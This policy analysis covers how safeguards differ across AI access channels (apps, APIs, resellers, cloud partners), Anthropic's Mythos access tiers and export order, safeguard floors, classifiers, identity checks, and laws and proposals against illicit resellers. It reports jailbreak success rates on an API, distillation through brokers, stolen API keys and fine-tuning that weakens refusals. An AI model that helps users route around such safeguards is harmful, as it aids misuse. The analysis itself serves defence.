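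Anthropic's first choices favoured organisations with a wide reach. When it expanded Project Glasswing in June, Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Favouring such organisations is a sensible way to share scarce access, because fixing widely used software protects many people who never applied. A rural hospital benefits when its software supplier fixes a flaw, but the supplier can't fix mistakes in how the hospital set up its own network.

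Foreign organisations had to wait longer. Bug.hr's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu* reports that the first group of about 50 was mostly American, and that banks, regulators and governments elsewhere pressed for access. The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful 'Mythos' AI* lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among those added.

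Later that month, a US export order shut down most versions of the model. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA was cut off, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still limited to certain US organisations, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (eWeek, 2026). An agency that protects European infrastructure can't rely on a tool that another government may withdraw within days. Better vetting wouldn't solve this, because the order didn't depend on whether ENISA had passed Anthropic's checks.

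The October rules address part of the objection. Independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software and people who earn rewards for reporting flaws can now apply for Defense Access to get help confirming that a flaw is real. Anthropic doesn't list American nationality as a condition. But they can't apply for Red Team Access, which covers writing exploits, and software companies sometimes ignore a report until somebody demonstrates an attack. OpenAI also excludes individual applicants from Red.

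The developers have a reason to keep these tiers small. If each approved organisation has a chance *r* of losing control of its access in a given year, and *n* organisations have access, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *r* is 0.1% (an invented figure), the chance is about 5% for 50 organisations, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. Small organisations may have a higher *r* because they have less money for security. But shutting them out leaves them easier to attack, and attackers often reach a large company through a small supplier.

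A small organisation, such as a hospital, can hire an approved firm to do the work as a managed service. One well-protected team then serves many clients, which keeps *n* low. This works only if the organisation can pay the firm and the firm is available when an attack begins.

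## What protection should every channel have, and who can require it?

Every channel should block help with the gravest harms, such as biological weapons, and allow someone to trace and stop a person who keeps trying. Other safeguards can reasonably vary with who uses the channel. Developers can already require most of this minimum from the companies that offer their models. Governments require less, since the main laws in Europe and the United States make large developers assess and reduce serious risks but don't list safeguards that every channel must have.

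### Three designs

A developer can give all its channels identical safeguards, tailor the safeguards fully to each channel, or set a safeguard floor and tailor above it. To define the floor more exactly, let *w*<sub>h,k</sub> be the share of attempts at harm *h* that succeed on channel *k*. A floor sets a limit *f*<sub>h</sub> for each harm and requires

*w*<sub>h,k</sub> ≤ *f*<sub>h</sub> for every channel *k*.

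Full tailoring has no such limit. Identical safeguards go further than a floor, because no channel may be stricter or looser than another.

Three people might send requests to the same model. One wants to make a virus more contagious, another wants to break into a company's network, and a third, who may be 15, wants romantic role-play.

If every channel has the same strict setting, the model refuses all three. Nobody gains by changing channels, but penetration testers lose a tool and adults lose harmless entertainment. If every channel has the same loose setting, the intruder gets the same help as the tester, and the 15-year-old gets the same role-play as an adult. Commercial pressure favours the loose setting. Steel and colleagues point out that a company loses users to its rivals if its chatbot refuses too much, but rarely loses a customer when the chatbot harms someone.

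Under full tailoring, each channel's operator decides which safeguards it has. If every operator chooses well, this interferes least with legitimate work. A bank can rely on its own monitoring, and a tool that sorts invoices doesn't need to refer users to a crisis line. But if even one operator in a hundred forgets to block dangerous requests about viruses, a determined person can get help by finding that operator's channel.

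A floor would block the virus request on every channel. The answer to the second request could depend on whether the developer has vetted the user, and the answer to the third on the user's age. The floor would still hinder some honest virologists, and it would not address harms missing from its list. It also works badly for harms that depend on context. For example, a limit on direct answers about suicide could prevent a tool built for clinicians from answering their questions.

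The floor is the best of the three designs as long as the list is short. The main difficulty is proving that a channel meets it. If *n* independent attacks on a channel all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 failed attacks. Testing six harms on seven channels would take about 12,600, and real attackers adapt to what they see. A developer could instead require particular measures on every channel, which is easier to check, and test the results on a sample. The risk is that a channel has the measures but they don't work.

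### Raising the weakest channel

A channel can be weak because the company that runs the model doesn't know who is using it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the think tank CNAS of how Chinese companies copy American models, divides the warning signs into the content of requests, the requester's identity, the network the requests come from, and behaviour over time. A developer sees nearly all of this on its own API. A broker that passes on requests under its own name hides the identity and the network, though the content of each request still reaches the model. The broker can also spread one customer's requests over several companies, so that none of them sees the pattern.

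The minimum protection on every channel should start with **classifiers for the gravest harms**. The model already has to read every document a law firm submits, which weakens the privacy objection to having a classifier read them too. The developer can also run a classifier without keeping the document. Anthropic does this for customers with zero data retention, though it keeps the classifier's results.

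Wrongly blocked requests are harder to reduce than computing costs. Suppose one request in a million seeks help with a biological weapon, and a classifier blocks one harmless request in 1,000. It then blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one it receives. At one error in 100,000, the ratio falls to about ten to one, which may be acceptable for a harm this grave but would be far too high for spam. To reduce computing costs, Anthropic described a 2024 plan for monitoring answers after the fact, in which a small, cheap model would scan everything and a stronger one would examine only what looked suspicious.

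**Identity checks by resellers** would restore some of the information that a broker hides. But customers would have to give identity documents to small companies that may not protect them well, and the checks would cost those companies money and drive away some customers. A reseller could limit the burden by checking only people who want the most capable models or send a large volume of requests. It could also have a specialist service do the checks, so that it never holds the documents itself.

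CNAS sees some leverage over brokers, because they depend on continued access to American models. An illicit reseller has an incentive not to check its customers, because they pay to stay hidden. And a misuser who runs free routing software on their own computer doesn't go through a reseller that could check them.

A developer can tell a reseller's customers apart without learning their names if the reseller attaches **an identifier for each end user** to its requests, as OpenAI already recommends. An identifier can also let the developer build a profile of someone who never agreed to deal with it. To reduce that risk, the reseller can use a random code that is different for each developer, and only the reseller would know whose it is. The developer can then block one customer's code without affecting the others. Most businesses could add these codes with little engineering work because they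 already have user accounts. A dishonest reseller could issue a new code after every block, so the developer would also need to watch for resellers whose users seem to be replaced unusually often.

**Sharing bans between channels** would stop someone banned by the developer from switching to a cloud platform, but it would also spread mistakes. If each of five companies wrongly bans one user in 10,000, and they honour each other's bans, an innocent user's chance of losing all five services is about five in 10,000. Companies could reduce this harm by treating another company's ban as a reason to investigate, and by offering an appeal.

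American companies also worry about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what a provider may disclose about its customers. CNAS argues that the government could resolve much of this concern by issuing guidance. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, and a 2015 law added an exemption. But misuse of a paid AI service involves neither malware nor a break-in, so it doesn't clearly fall under those rules. CNAS wants new guidance to cover account details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashes of suspicious requests, and to exclude personal information about legitimate users.

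Companies can compare requests without showing them to each other by sharing hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. Technology companies already use hashes to find copies of terrorist videos. The method is well suited to detecting distillation, where a company may send thousands of similar requests through several channels. It would be much less useful against someone who asks once for ransomware in their own words, because there would be no other request to match.

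Professional resellers expect bans. According to CNAS, one large reseller lists their cost among its ordinary business expenses.

**Safety tests on each channel** raise few privacy problems, since researchers write the requests themselves. Cantor and colleagues, who found more direct answers to questions about suicide through APIs than through apps, conclude that evaluations and policies must consider access channels. They warn against assuming that an app's safety carries over to its API or to products built on it. Their evidence supports this even though it doesn't show which safeguard made the difference, because a person in distress uses the finished product and is affected by its answers whichever layer failed.

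Testing can be expensive, and a developer couldn't test every partner's product in every language. Language can matter as much as the channel does. Steel and colleagues' attacks on Gemini's API succeeded in 77% of English runs and 47% of French ones. A developer could test one example of each configuration, then add the partners with the most users or the most vulnerable users. It should give detailed results to a regulator, or publish them after fixing the weaknesses, because a public ranking of channels by weakness would help attackers.

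### What developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework for managing their models' most severe risks, but none promises identical safeguards on every channel.

In October 2024, Anthropic came close to describing a minimum level of protection for every channel. Its non-binding plan was to use standard safeguards for general access, such as the Claude app and the API. It would adjust them only in cases like safety testing, after examining whether the partner was trustworthy and the use beneficial. Anthropic called this vetting a "compensating control", meaning a protection that makes up for the one removed. It also listed consistency across platforms among the problems that needed more research.

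The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a danger threshold only if stricter protections, called ASL-3, were in place. Two of the criteria for those protections dealt with access channels. Under "Third-party environments", Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the other criteria on a partner's platform with different safeguards. Under "Trusted users", it could make exemptions by setting rules for giving some users a version with reduced safeguards.

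Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and describes it as a "voluntary framework". Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. The policy now relies heavily on a published roadmap of safety goals and on Risk Reports, which Anthropic says quantify risk across all its deployed models. A total for each model could hide a weak channel, so it matters whether the reports break the figures down by channel. Section 3.6 provides for external reviewers, who could ask for that breakdown. Anthropic's separate rules for Covered Models deal with channels more directly, since they also apply on other companies' clouds. Those rules include exemptions from data retention for approved customers.

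The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. It also calls for a new assessment when deployment conditions change enough to make the old one unreliable, for example through fine-tuning or the release of the model's parameters. Adding an ordinary cloud platform might or might not count as such a change. The framework also allows exemptions, because its list of possible safeguards includes restricting access to trusted users.

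Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, requires a safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches a critical capability level. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The requirement doesn't mention channels, so it leaves open whether one case can cover the Gemini app, the API and customers who fine-tune the model. A careful reviewer would insist on separate evidence where the safeguards differ.

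### What the laws attach to

The table shows how four laws would probably apply to an API with looser safeguards than the app, and to an unauthorised reseller. Canada's is still a bill, in the form the government introduced.

| Law | Status | Who has the duties | A looser API | A reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the most capable | Covered for large-scale risks | Not as a model provider, unless it changes the model substantially |
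| Canada's Bill C-34 | Introduced June 10, 2026 | Consumer chatbot services, among others | Not the API itself, but perhaps a chatbot built on it | Only if it runs a consumer chatbot |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers of the most capable models | Covered for catastrophic risks | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Large developers of the most capable models | Covered for catastrophic risks | No |

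The EU AI Act's duties apply to the model itself, so a developer can't escape them by offering the model through an API. Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of putting a model on the market. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to test them against attack and to reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Under Measure 5.1 of its safety chapter, signatories agree to use safeguards that suit the way they release and distribute the model, and one option is to limit access to vetted users. This measure comes closest to a legal duty to consider every channel, but the developer still decides what each channel needs.

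A partner that fine-tunes the model usually doesn't have these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is large, which roughly means that fine-tuning took at least a third of the computing power used for the original training. A business that weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 5,000 tax questions uses far less.

California's law also covers APIs and fine-tuning services as well as apps, because it defines deploying a model as making it available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with software. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer promised in its framework to put a classifier on every channel, leaving one out could break the law, but the developer writes the framework and can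 promise less.

California's law defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Dangerous answers about suicide from an API with weak safeguards therefore don't meet the definition. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, but it set a shorter deadline than California's for reporting serious incidents, at 72 hours.

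Canada's Bill C-34, which focuses on products rather than models, would create a Digital Safety Commission and give consumer chatbot services their own safety duties. The government had reportedly considered leaving chatbots out and regulating them later. Steel and colleagues support including them, and argue that the law should regulate the deployed product, including which model it uses. That approach would help protect the lonely teenager on a companionship app, provided the app is large or risky enough for the regulator to notice, but it would do little to stop a fraudster with an API account.

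Laws that regulate models and laws that regulate products therefore complement each other. Model laws require the developer to consider dangerous capabilities on every channel where it offers them, and product laws require the company closest to vulnerable users to protect those users. Illicit resellers escape both because they are not the developer and usually are not a consumer service that a regulator could find.

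Governments can also restrict access by ordering a company to act. The US order of June 12, 2026 led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It covered everyone who wasn't American, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government lifted the restrictions within three weeks. Such an order is fast and can reach every authorised channel, but it is hard to apply precisely. For example, a business customer on an API may be American while its users are not, and the developer often can't see who those users are.

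### Proposals against resellers

Feldman, Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao argue in Lawfare in November 2026 that the US government already has the tools to go after resellers who offer Claude and ChatGPT in China. They are right about some resellers. CNAS thinks that, under existing law, using fraudulent credentials may count as wire fraud and unauthorised computer access, and handling the payments could be money laundering.

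Enforcement abroad is slower. In Microsoft's case over stolen access to its Azure OpenAI service, the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. A reseller can close and reopen under another name long before a foreign court responds to a request.

CNAS proposes adding foreign resellers and careless brokers to the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. It also wants the government to help American companies recognise a reseller that returns under a new name by looking for the same staff, servers or payment channels. But when CNAS wrote in early June, the Commerce Department didn't treat API answers as controlled goods, so listing a reseller might not forbid American companies to answer its requests. It would still damage the reseller's reputation and oblige those companies to screen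 for it.

The order to Anthropic came ten days after CNAS published this analysis. Anthropic described it as an export controls directive, but the government didn't publish the order, so it is unclear whether the Commerce Department had changed its view or relied on another power. To make the government's authority clear, CNAS had wanted the president to declare a national emergency over the copying of American models, which would let him forbid American companies to serve named foreign customers. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services and APIs.

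Some customers can get access without an illicit reseller. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* describes reports that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to China's military, but that list mainly restricts what the Pentagon buys. The subsidiaries could pass an honest identity check because the law didn't forbid the sale. Google allows its services in Hong Kong under rules that ban distillation, while OpenAI doesn't offer its services there. Because each developer sets its own limits, a buyer turned away by one can try another, and stricter checks by resellers wouldn't change that.

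These proposals are designed mainly to keep American models from Chinese competitors and the Chinese state, and they would do less about other misuse. A sanctions list wouldn't include someone who stole a furniture company's API key last week, and the French-speaking activist who attacked political parties with stolen keys didn't depend on a Chinese reseller. The proposals could also cut off the many programmers who buy from resellers only because they have no legal way to use the models. CNAS considers those customers part of the problem, since their payments keep the resellers in business and their requests hide the dangerous ones.

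A developer can set requirements for lawful brokers sooner than Congress can. It can make end-user identifiers and checks on heavy users a condition of supplying the model, and stop supplying any broker that doesn't comply. The broker might send those customers to a less demanding competitor, so several developers have reason to adopt the same condition. They would first need to be sure that agreeing on it didn't break antitrust law.
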